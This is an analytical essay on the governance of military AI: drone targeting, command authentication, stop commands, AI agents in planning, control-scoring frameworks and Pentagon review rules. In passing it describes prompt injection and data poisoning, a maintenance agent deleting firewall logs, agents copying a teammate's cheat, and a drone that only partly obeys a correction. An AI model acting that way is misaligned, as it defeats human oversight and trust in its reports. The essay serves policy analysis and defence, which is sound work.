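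The website Trench Art reports that short-range attack drones got AI targeting on a large scale from 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri based partly on interviews with soldiers and developers, found that people still make the decisions to kill. Most front-line AI does narrower jobs such as final guidance, course correction and target tracking.

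The evidence on how well this guidance works is mixed. Kostiuk and colleagues write that even modest aiming software raised hit rates over manual control against moving vehicles and dug-in positions. A pilot told Reuters that without AI guidance he could never have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away. But Bohdan, a front-line drone pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The pilots may have used different products at different times, so both could be right.

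Ukraine also uses AI guidance to shoot down attack drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. That is a small number compared with the hundreds of drones that, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, may arrive in one night. These strikes show that the method works in combat, but not how reliable it is. Public accounts of AI guidance mostly describe hits, so they don't show how often the software locks on to the wrong object.

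Final guidance of this kind is compatible with the lost-link rule, because a person has already chosen the target. A problem arises when jamming cuts the link before the pilot can see a target. A drone that loses contact 20 km from its target would fly alone for 12 minutes at 100 km an hour. It could still hit a fixed target that someone selected before launch, such as a fuel depot, but to attack a convoy it would have to find the trucks itself.

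Some drones may already do this. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* describes the American-designed Hornet, which can reportedly fly itself inside Russian-held territory and identify targets before striking. The article warns that it is very hard to establish what the AI does. President Zelensky said in May that Ukraine's strikes beyond 20 km had quadrupled between February and April 2026, but that figure does not show how many of them used AI or were aimed at targets that no person had picked.

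Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. An enemy cannot jam the cable, so the pilot can steer the drone or call off the attack up to the last moment. Kostiuk and colleagues put the usual range of Russian models at 10 to 25 km, with some reports of 65 km. The cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, but at short range it gives an army a practical way to keep a person in charge.

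### Protecting a weapon from takeover

An enemy could take over a drone by sending it convincing false commands. The main protection is to authenticate commands. The headquarters and the drone share a secret key, which is a long random number. The headquarters calculates a short code from each command and the key, and sends the code with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. An enemy without the key could not forge a new command, even after recording thousands of genuine ones.

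The enemy could still record a genuine order to resume firing and replay it later. To prevent this, each command carries a higher number than the last, and the drone rejects any command whose number it has already received. Similarly, Oktenli suggests that permission to attack should lapse if the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the shot.

All this depends on keeping the keys secret, which is difficult when thousands of drones crash and the enemy can recover some of them. Tamper resistance means making a captured weapon hard to study or alter, for example with a chip that erases its key when someone opens the case. Giving each drone its own key that expires after the mission also helps. The enemy would then recover only an expired key that had worked on a single drone.

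Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that interference could cause, along with repeated cyber testing. The HALO Act would put similar protections into law. Neither the directive nor section 3 of the bill expressly mentions authenticated commands, though the cybersecurity standards they rely on may cover them.

An enemy can also mislead a weapon without giving it orders. Kostiuk and colleagues describe electronic warfare units transmitting false coordinates, which could lead a drone out of its permitted area while it appeared to be in the right place. A second navigation source can expose the deception. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones compare roads, rivers and other features on camera with stored satellite images to find their position without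 GPS.

The attack could also begin long before the weapon reaches a battlefield. Someone with access to the training data might alter it so that the targeting model ignored any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof, a technique called data poisoning. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual US defence law, requires the Pentagon to work with industry and universities on a security framework for AI systems that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats.

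The Pentagon must then apply the resulting practices to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI, through changes to its procurement rules or similar action. This could matter more than another instruction to the armed forces, since private companies build most of the software. However, under the law the Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that it will put speed first. They quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon had to give Congress a progress report on section 1513 by 16 June 2026.

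### When the enemy can use the stop command

A stop command has to work when equipment is damaged and the crew is under stress, which is a reason to keep it simple and to have several ways of sending it. But a simple command could also make it easier for an enemy to switch off an air defence battery just before an attack.

Suppose one channel delivers a stop command 90 percent of the time and gives the enemy a 1 percent chance of triggering a false stop. With three independent channels, at least one would work 99.9 percent of the time, but the enemy's chance would rise to about 3 percent. In practice a single jammer might block all three, so the army could take on a higher risk of false stops and gain little reliability.

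A weapon's permission to fire can also be set to expire unless the operator keeps renewing it, so a weapon that loses its link stops firing when its permission runs out. If permission lasted 60 seconds, the gun in the earlier example could attack at most 12 times after losing contact. Cutting this to 10 seconds would limit it to two attacks, but an enemy could then stop it from firing by jamming the link for 10 seconds.

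The right balance depends on how much harm a false stop would do. For a munition that hunts radars, a false stop usually means a missed target, so the munition should stop attacking in doubtful cases. For a gun protecting a ship, it could mean losing the ship. Instead of stopping, the gun could hand control to the sailors on board, who could keep firing it manually.

Armed forces can also limit the damage from a stolen key by ensuring that no single command shuts down every weapon they own. A supplier that can disable its product remotely creates the same danger, because an enemy might break into the supplier's systems.

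A switch on the weapon itself avoids much of this problem on the ground or on a ship, since nobody can press it by radio. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were stationed with them. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that those people could shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned, and that the 2023 directive dropped the requirement. A gun defending a base can now be exempt even if its operator supervises it over a network and nobody is beside it. The gun is exempt because an operator can intervene, but the operator loses that ability if the link fails while the gun is firing.

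## Rules for AI agents in planning and command

An AI agent in a headquarters is harder to stop at the right moment than a gun. A gun does one thing, and the people beside it can usually tell when to switch it off. An agent may spend hours reading intelligence reports, drawing up options and sending requests to other software. It doesn't fire weapons itself, but its work can influence who fires and at what.

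The Pentagon had deployed more than 60,000 agents by May 2026, its chief AI officer said in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). His examples included agents for searching the US Code and for answering questions about the law of armed conflict. He also described an "Agentic Warfighting" project with US European Command, which is meant to improve decision-making and automate processes.

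### Why rules for weapons fit agents badly

Engagement limits suit a weapon with a narrow job, such as the Harpy. An agent's job is much less fixed.

Suppose a commander tells an agent to watch a river crossing. The agent has to interpret whether the order covers only the bridge or also the roads leading to it, and decide which reports and camera feeds matter. If fog blocks a camera, the agent revises its plan. It may then call other software to move a drone, and that software may have permissions the commander never considered.

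The usual limits on armed drones do little to constrain AI agents used in planning and command. A geographic boundary can confine a drone, but it doesn't restrict a program that reads databases covering the whole country. A cap on the number of attacks has no effect on an agent that doesn't carry out attacks. A stop command halts the agent but doesn't recall messages it has already sent, which other units may be acting on. Directive 3000.09 ordinarily does not apply to such software.

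The European Union's AI Act, which excludes purely military systems, has run into a similar difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. Agents strain all of these assumptions. For example, an agent that gains access to a new tool after officials approve it is no longer quite the system they approved.

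### Whether agents displace human judgment

Some agents may be incompatible with any rule that relies on human judgment. Davidovic (2026), a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes this argument in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* about agents built on large language models and used in lethal operations, particularly for data fusion (combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture) and battle management (assigning sensors, units and weapons to tasks). Davidovic holds that agents in these jobs make human judgment ineffective even if a person approves every strike.

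AI agents are useful partly because they can take initiative, for instance by sending another drone to look at an uncertain target, and can decide when to ask a person. They can also interpret messy data, for example by judging that a radar reading of 45 mph and a camera reading of 38 mph probably come from the same vehicle. They break a goal like air superiority over a sector into smaller goals, which they reorder when a new aircraft appears. They also update their memory as they work, so an agent might raise its threat assessment because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush.

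With these abilities, the agent rather than people decides when there is enough evidence, what the commander's words require, and which past events are relevant. It may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who then can't easily tell whether the agent made a mistake or had better information.

Davidovic sets what the paper calls a modest minimum for human judgment, which must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. If a missile hits one truck and not another mainly because an agent trusted one sensor and ignored a second, the approving officer's judgment explains very little. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police withheld a video alibi. The prosecutor filed the charges, but the withheld evidence explains the mistake.

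Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercise when they design and test an agent may not be enough, because the agent may rework its goals so much that neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's explain the result. Davidovic also thinks that supervising the agent while it works would not help much, because it processes too much for a person to follow. People would need another AI system to monitor it, and would end up judging whether that system worked instead of whether the target was right.

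The comparison with the prosecutor is persuasive, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Courts still rely on the police even though evidence is sometimes withheld. Many legal systems require the prosecution to disclose evidence that helps the accused, and defence lawyers can look for their own. A headquarters could similarly keep whatever the agent discarded and give an analyst with separate access an hour to look for reasons not to strike. This would probably put a person's judgment back into the explanation when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, but it would not work for a missile launcher that may leave in two minutes.

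Commanders have also always depended on other people to filter information. *Beyond Linear Planning*, an article published by Marine Corps University, observes that human planners oversimplify because of their cognitive limits, while AI simplifies for computational efficiency and to meet its goals. An article in Small Wars Journal describes AI systems on Pentagon networks as increasingly determining which data count and how options reach commanders. Davidovic could reply that a staff officer can be held responsible for leaving something out. This difference is real, but it concerns responsibility more than accuracy. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab was apparently a human mistake, and the argument does not show that agents would make more such mistakes.

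The paper is also inconsistent about whether the displacement is unavoidable. Davidovic writes that even if engineers code explicit points at which an agent must consult a person, a language model will still interpret them. Yet the paper also recommends including control software that no language model interprets. If such software can work, an armed force can decide for itself when an agent must stop and consult a person.

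Davidovic concedes that there is no public evidence of language-model agents in Lattice, the Anduril battle-management platform that is the paper's main example. There is clearer evidence of demand for them. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

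The Pentagon's Agent Network, which draws up options for commanders, comes close to what Davidovic describes. In the Department of War's announcement, Stanley said it keeps human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". By Davidovic's standard, choosing among the options would not be enough to make that true. Someone would also need the time and ability to open the underlying reports and see what the agents had dropped. The announcement promises testing and oversight but does not address these points, and it presents speed as a main benefit.

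The argument is strongest for fast attacks in which an agent supplies everything the approving officer knows. Davidovic nevertheless considers it unrealistic to ban agents from data fusion and intelligence analysis, because armed forces already use some forms of them. The paper instead recommends better testing, stronger oversight and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. A narrower ban looks more feasible, such as one on planned strikes for which all the evidence came through a single agent.

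### A score for human control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) treats control as something that rises and falls during a mission. The paper proposes measuring control continuously and restricting agents as it declines. It identifies six ways control can fail and defines a measure for each, from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent takes an order to mean something the operator did not intend | How closely the agent's reading matches the intended one |
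| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change divided by intended change, compared with a target |
| Belief resistance | The agent's own assessment outweighs the operator's | 1 minus the largest gap in confidence, as a share of the maximum allowed |
| Commitment irreversibility | Small steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share of the irreversibility budget that remains |
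| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date | 1 minus the time since the last check-in, as a share of the maximum allowed |
| Cascade severance | Agents react to each other's odd behaviour and become harder to correct | Share of agents that respond and follow their orders |

For example, if an operator is 20 percent confident that a truck carries weapons and the agent is 70 percent confident, the gap is 50 percentage points.

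The irreversibility budget limits how much an agent can do that can't be reversed. Each action has an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. A database query that changes nothing scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. When the total reaches the budget the commander set, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. This should catch a series of minor steps that each look harmless.

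The overall score is the lowest of the six measures. An average could hide a serious problem, since five measures of 1.0 and one of 0.1 average 0.85. The lowest score, 0.1, would put the agents in the most restrictive of five levels.

| Score | Level | What the agents may do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more check-ins and closer review |
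| 0.4 to just under 0.6 | Restricted | Take only reversible actions, with the budget frozen |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves and hold position, with a person authorising each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a preset routine, such as returning to base |

Software outside the agent would enforce these restrictions, for instance by removing its access to tools, so the agent could not reason its way around them.

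### The eight-drone scenario

Sahoo illustrates the framework with an imaginary drone mission and invented figures, so the example shows how the framework should operate but is not evidence that it works.

Eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing and check in with their commander every 15 minutes. Each has an irreversibility budget of 5.0. The group's budget is 25.0, so the drones cannot all use their full individual budgets, which total 40.0.

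| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Budget | Check-in | Group | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | Normal |

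At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data, and the commander orders more frequent check-ins. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target. The score drops to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions.

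At minute 33, the commander resets this drone's assessments that relied on the false data, and the drone rebuilds them from verified sources. The score recovers to 0.71. After a scheduled check-in at minute 45, the score reaches 0.86 and the drones return to normal operations.

Some of the paper's numbers do not fit its own formulas. The budget measure is 1 minus the fraction of the budget spent, so a drone that has spent 2.0 of its 5.0 scores 0.6. Any further spending puts it in restricted mode with most of its budget left. Restricted mode then freezes the budget, so a commander who sets a budget of 5.0 is in practice setting one of little more than 2.0. A separate budget alert comes only when the measure falls below 0.3, after the drone has spent more than 3.5, which would be too late to be useful.

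The final score of 0.86 is possible only if somebody renewed the budget. At minute 33, 1.45 of the 5.0 budget had been spent, leaving the budget measure at 0.71. Spending only accumulates, so the measure cannot rise without a renewal, and the overall score cannot be higher than its lowest part. The framework lets commanders renew a budget, but the scenario includes no mention of a renewal. Without one, the score could not have exceeded 0.71, and the drones would have stayed under elevated monitoring.

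The target for corrections also changes during the mission. The scores at minutes 0 and 33 imply a target of 1.0, but the score at minute 28 implies 0.6. With a target of 1.0 throughout, the overall score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the minimal level.

The group measure has a more practical weakness. If three of the eight drones stopped following orders, the measure would be 5/8, or about 0.63. Based on this value alone, the group would remain at the elevated level, where drones may still take irreversible actions.

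Sahoo could repair most of this by setting separate thresholds for each measure. The framework also counts disagreement with the operator as a loss of control, which is harder to fix. The operator in the scenario is right, but suppose an agent is 90 percent confident that a building is a school, while an operator with an old database is only 10 percent confident. The gap would lower the score, and the operator could reset the agent's assessment. Sahoo would have agents flag such disagreements and show their evidence, but an explicit order from the operator normally prevails. It would be safer to refer the disagreement to someone else before anyone erased it.

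An enemy could also plant false data to lower the score and make the drones restrict themselves, much as jamming can create a safe zone. Sahoo acknowledges this danger, the extra work for operators, and the need to calibrate the measures. For now, the irreversibility budget seems more useful than the overall score, because a headquarters could adopt it without first working out how to measure an agent's understanding of an order.

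### Permissions, approvals and logs

Simpler rules are already available in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guide with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guide notes that agents increasingly operate in the defence sector. Its central rule is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

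The guide suggests separate roles for agents that read, coordinate and act. In a headquarters, one agent might search intelligence files without being able to change them or send anything out. Another could use the results to plan a supply convoy's route. Only a third agent could submit the order, and it could not change the plan. An enemy might still hide instructions in a document that the reading agent opens, an attack called prompt injection. The agent might then pass on false information, but it could not order the convoy to move.

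Permissions also have to cover the person making the request. In one of the guide's examples, a user asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the user should not be able to order this. A better system would check the authority of both the user and the agent before every action, instead of once at start-up, and would prevent agents from extending their own permissions.

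The guide calls for a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions these are. This answers part of Davidovic's concern about initiative, if ordinary code enforces the rule. For actions with moderate stakes, the guide recommends approval by several agents. This is a weaker safeguard because agents built on the same model may share its errors, and in Vaid's experiments most agents copied a cheat that a teammate had got away with.

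A person who approves an agent's actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose an agent moves 12 surveillance drones away from a border, one after another. A person could reverse any single move, but together the moves leave the border unwatched for an hour, and nobody can recover the missed surveillance. Approving 12 separate requests might also become routine, which makes automation bias more likely. A budget like Sahoo's could trigger one request that showed all the planned moves.

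However, a budget cannot replace human approval for serious steps. In Sahoo's example, each weapon-release authorisation uses 1.0 of a budget of 5.0, and an agent could transmit three authorisations before the budget measure restricted it. A person should have to approve each of them, whatever the budget.

The guide would also deny agents write access to logs and hold any request to delete records until a person had reviewed it. Making sense of the logs is harder, because agents generate long, repetitive records and some of the tools they use may act outside the monitored system. Investigators cannot simply repeat an instruction to find out what went wrong, because the agent may do something different. It would help to require a short standard record of the sources an agent used and discarded, the software it called and the person who approved each step.

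None of these rules fully answers Davidovic, because an agent with read-only access can still leave out the most important file. Analysts could check a random sample of what it discarded. Suppose an agent discards 2,000 reports, 40 of which matter. An analyst who reads 100 of them at random has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that matters. But if only one report matters, such as a single warning that a building has become a school, the chance is 5 percent. Sampling can therefore reveal a bad filter, but it is a poor way to protect a particular building. To do that, someone has to search for evidence about that building.

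The guide also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The National Security Agency, part of the US Defense Department, helped write it. About eight weeks later, the department announced Agent Network, whose uses include targeting. The guide is not binding, but Agent Network is hard to reconcile with it.

### The case for agents in lower-risk work

Agents are easiest to justify where people can find and undo mistakes without much effort. For example, an agent might look up a regulation and link to the text, draft a maintenance schedule or warn that a unit will run short of fuel in four days. The risk depends on both the task and who uses the answer. If an agent answers a question about the law of armed conflict incorrectly, a cadet may lose a mark in an exam, but people could die if an officer relies on the answer to approve a strike.

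Planning attacks is risky, but parts of it are easy to check. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH 2, AI tools produced 10 attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, according to Breaking Defense. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, though not all of their plans would have worked. People had supplied the targets, aircraft and weapons, so the tools did not choose what to attack.

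The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, too many for a small staff to find in an hour.

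The next experiment, DASH 3, produced a stronger result. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI tools made plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tools' plans were viable. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) points out that Air Force training does not usually cover the kind of scenario used, which may have put the human planners at a disadvantage.

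It is unclear whether any of these tools were agents built on large language models. The results still make a good case for using AI to work out routes, fuel and timing, because ordinary software can check the answers. They don't show that AI can tell whether a building on the target list is still a barracks.

An article from Harvard's Belfer Center urges the Pentagon to adopt agents faster for war planning. It argues that they could reduce groupthink and warns that an enemy could have them while the United States still relies on traditional methods. Agents could probably counter groupthink best by challenging plans that people had written. If an agent invented an objection to a strike, staff would lose some time checking it, whereas an invented reason to strike could kill someone.

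In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and permissions. An armed force should not automatically approve an agent for a new task just because it succeeded at another, since scheduling truck repairs well is very little evidence that an agent can assess intelligence reports.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

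Congress has told the Pentagon to prepare for systems far more capable than these. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the department to create an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, leads it jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), its mandate covers AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence, which the section does not define.

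The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing such systems and reducing their risks. It must also forecast how the technology, including AI agents, will develop and study what adversaries may do with it. Its strategy has to include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" in place "to the extent practical", and an assessment of whether people can override the AI. The phrase "to the extent practical" is vague enough that a commander could argue human decisions were impractical whenever the enemy's AI was faster.

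The committee may also struggle to do the work. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and that its senior members may delegate the job to people with less authority. It only has to meet every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the committee existed, and none seems to have appeared since, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

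Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in March to stress the committee's importance for competition with China, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked for a briefing within 60 days.

The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report. The committee then continues until 31 December 2027, but the law sets no specific tasks for those last 11 months. The committee could use that time to test whether commanders can override the AI agents they already have.

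## Testing and approval before a system is fielded

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons cover a drone that picks its own targets, but mostly don't cover AI agents that plan operations. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a drone before its formal development begins, and again before troops use it. Their decision depends heavily on tests, which are good at exposing common faults but much worse at proving that a serious fault is rare.

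### The senior review

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the organisation that wants a weapon, usually one of the military services, first works out whether the weapon can select and engage targets by itself. A drone with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode needs the senior review. A new version of an approved weapon may need another review, for example if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is likely to face have changed substantially. A standing working group, which includes officials responsible for policy, testing, law and AI, advises services that are unsure.

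The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. All three officials in each round must approve the weapon.

Formal development starts fairly late, so laboratory work and early experiments need no senior approval. In a major programme, development begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon moves from maturing the technology to engineering a product. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service can't avoid the second approval, for fielding, by calling a drone in a war zone an experiment. A service that bought a finished drone from a company would presumably need only that second approval.

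The officials have to verify these points:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps it within the commander's intentions, or makes it break off or ask | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to them | No separate check |
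| Safety and security | The design minimises failures and their consequences | Protections are in place, and so is a system for monitoring changes |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training and an interface they can understand |
| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with the principles |
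| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The checks before fielding are weaker than they look. The directive calls for testing of the limits on time and area, but the officials don't have to confirm separately that the finished weapon stays within them. They must verify that tests assess the weapon's reliability, but the directive sets no failure rate that would disqualify it. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which leaves a great deal to the judgment of the three officials, who all work under the defense secretary.

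Critics also object that the review helps the Pentagon build autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 version made approval easier because project managers could now see what they had to do. A clear procedure can also make weapons safer, but only if officials sometimes refuse approval.

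### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels and fire only at objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone.

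The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the most open to abuse, since it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. Kallenborn gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with a gun for self-defence, which could fight enemy tanks without senior approval if it wandered near them. Tanks usually have people inside, so the restriction to objects does little to protect them.

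Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and a legal review, and the service should record why each one is exempt. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber weapons, so it does not require even these steps for them. A program that chose power stations and shut them down by itself would need no approval under the directive, although other Pentagon policies might restrict it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so on paper the service must still test an urgently needed weapon. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver can last.

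Congress added a reporting rule in December 2025. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a directive that replaces it. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex. The rule's main weakness is that Congress may learn of a waiver only after troops have used the weapon.

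Nobody outside the government can say how strict the senior review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer say whether any had, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Even a published yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would help, and it need not reveal how any weapon works.

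### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update that NSPM-11 ordered, though it may have an internal draft, so the update can't be compared with the 2023 version.

The White House memorandum indicates some of what a revision must contain. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for wider use of commercial AI. It also requires rigorous testing, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerable means people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

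Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Such an incident could prompt a host country to restrict American bases or flights, so an enemy would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked the Pentagon to explain by 26 June how it would guard against this, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

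He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A Pentagon official wrongly told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego because he trusts the armed forces to prioritise reliability. Republican Senator Mike Rounds said any policy could be out of date within six months.

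Hegseth has argued most forcefully for speed, calling "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable in a January speech. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a similar complaint about bureaucracy from a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Delay can kill people. If a working interceptor waits a year for approval, drones it could have stopped will reach their targets.

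However, the senior review probably does not delay most counter-drone weapons, since a supervised gun that defends a base by shooting down drones is already exempt. Faster purchasing and more test sites would help such weapons reach troops sooner without weakening the review of riskier ones. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations for improving the Pentagon's testing policies so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). A House subcommittee's proposals for the next defence act include a central register of test sites and authority to set up regional test hubs (House Armed Services Committee, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*).

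A revised directive may also have to assign duties to a new organisation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and is seeking acquisition powers for it. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. If the new command buys its own drones, someone has to be responsible for testing those too.

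### Legal reviews and Britain's rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, these cover every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review.

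A legal review mainly establishes whether a weapon can be used lawfully. For example, a drone that recognises tanks might pass because forces could use it lawfully in an empty desert, but passing would not make it lawful to use near a refugee camp. The lawyers also depend on engineers to tell them how often, and under what conditions, a weapon confuses tanks with tractors. Without that information, they cannot judge whether soldiers can direct it at military targets.

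Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the results or let outsiders check them. Relatively few states are known to conduct reviews regularly. It is unclear how far the duty to review extends to software that only recommends targets. Such software is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but a commander might use it as part of a new method of warfare.

Britain has joined the protocol, and its military lawyers carry out these reviews. Its 2022 policy on military AI rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added more detailed rules, Joint Service Publication 936, which require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The British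 rules cover AI throughout defence, including planning tools that the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but the directive is more specific about who must approve an autonomous weapon and when.

### What testing can show

Testing finds common faults quickly. If a drone wrongly attacks one tractor in 20, a test with 100 tractors has a more than 99 percent chance of exposing the fault. Rare faults are much harder to rule out.

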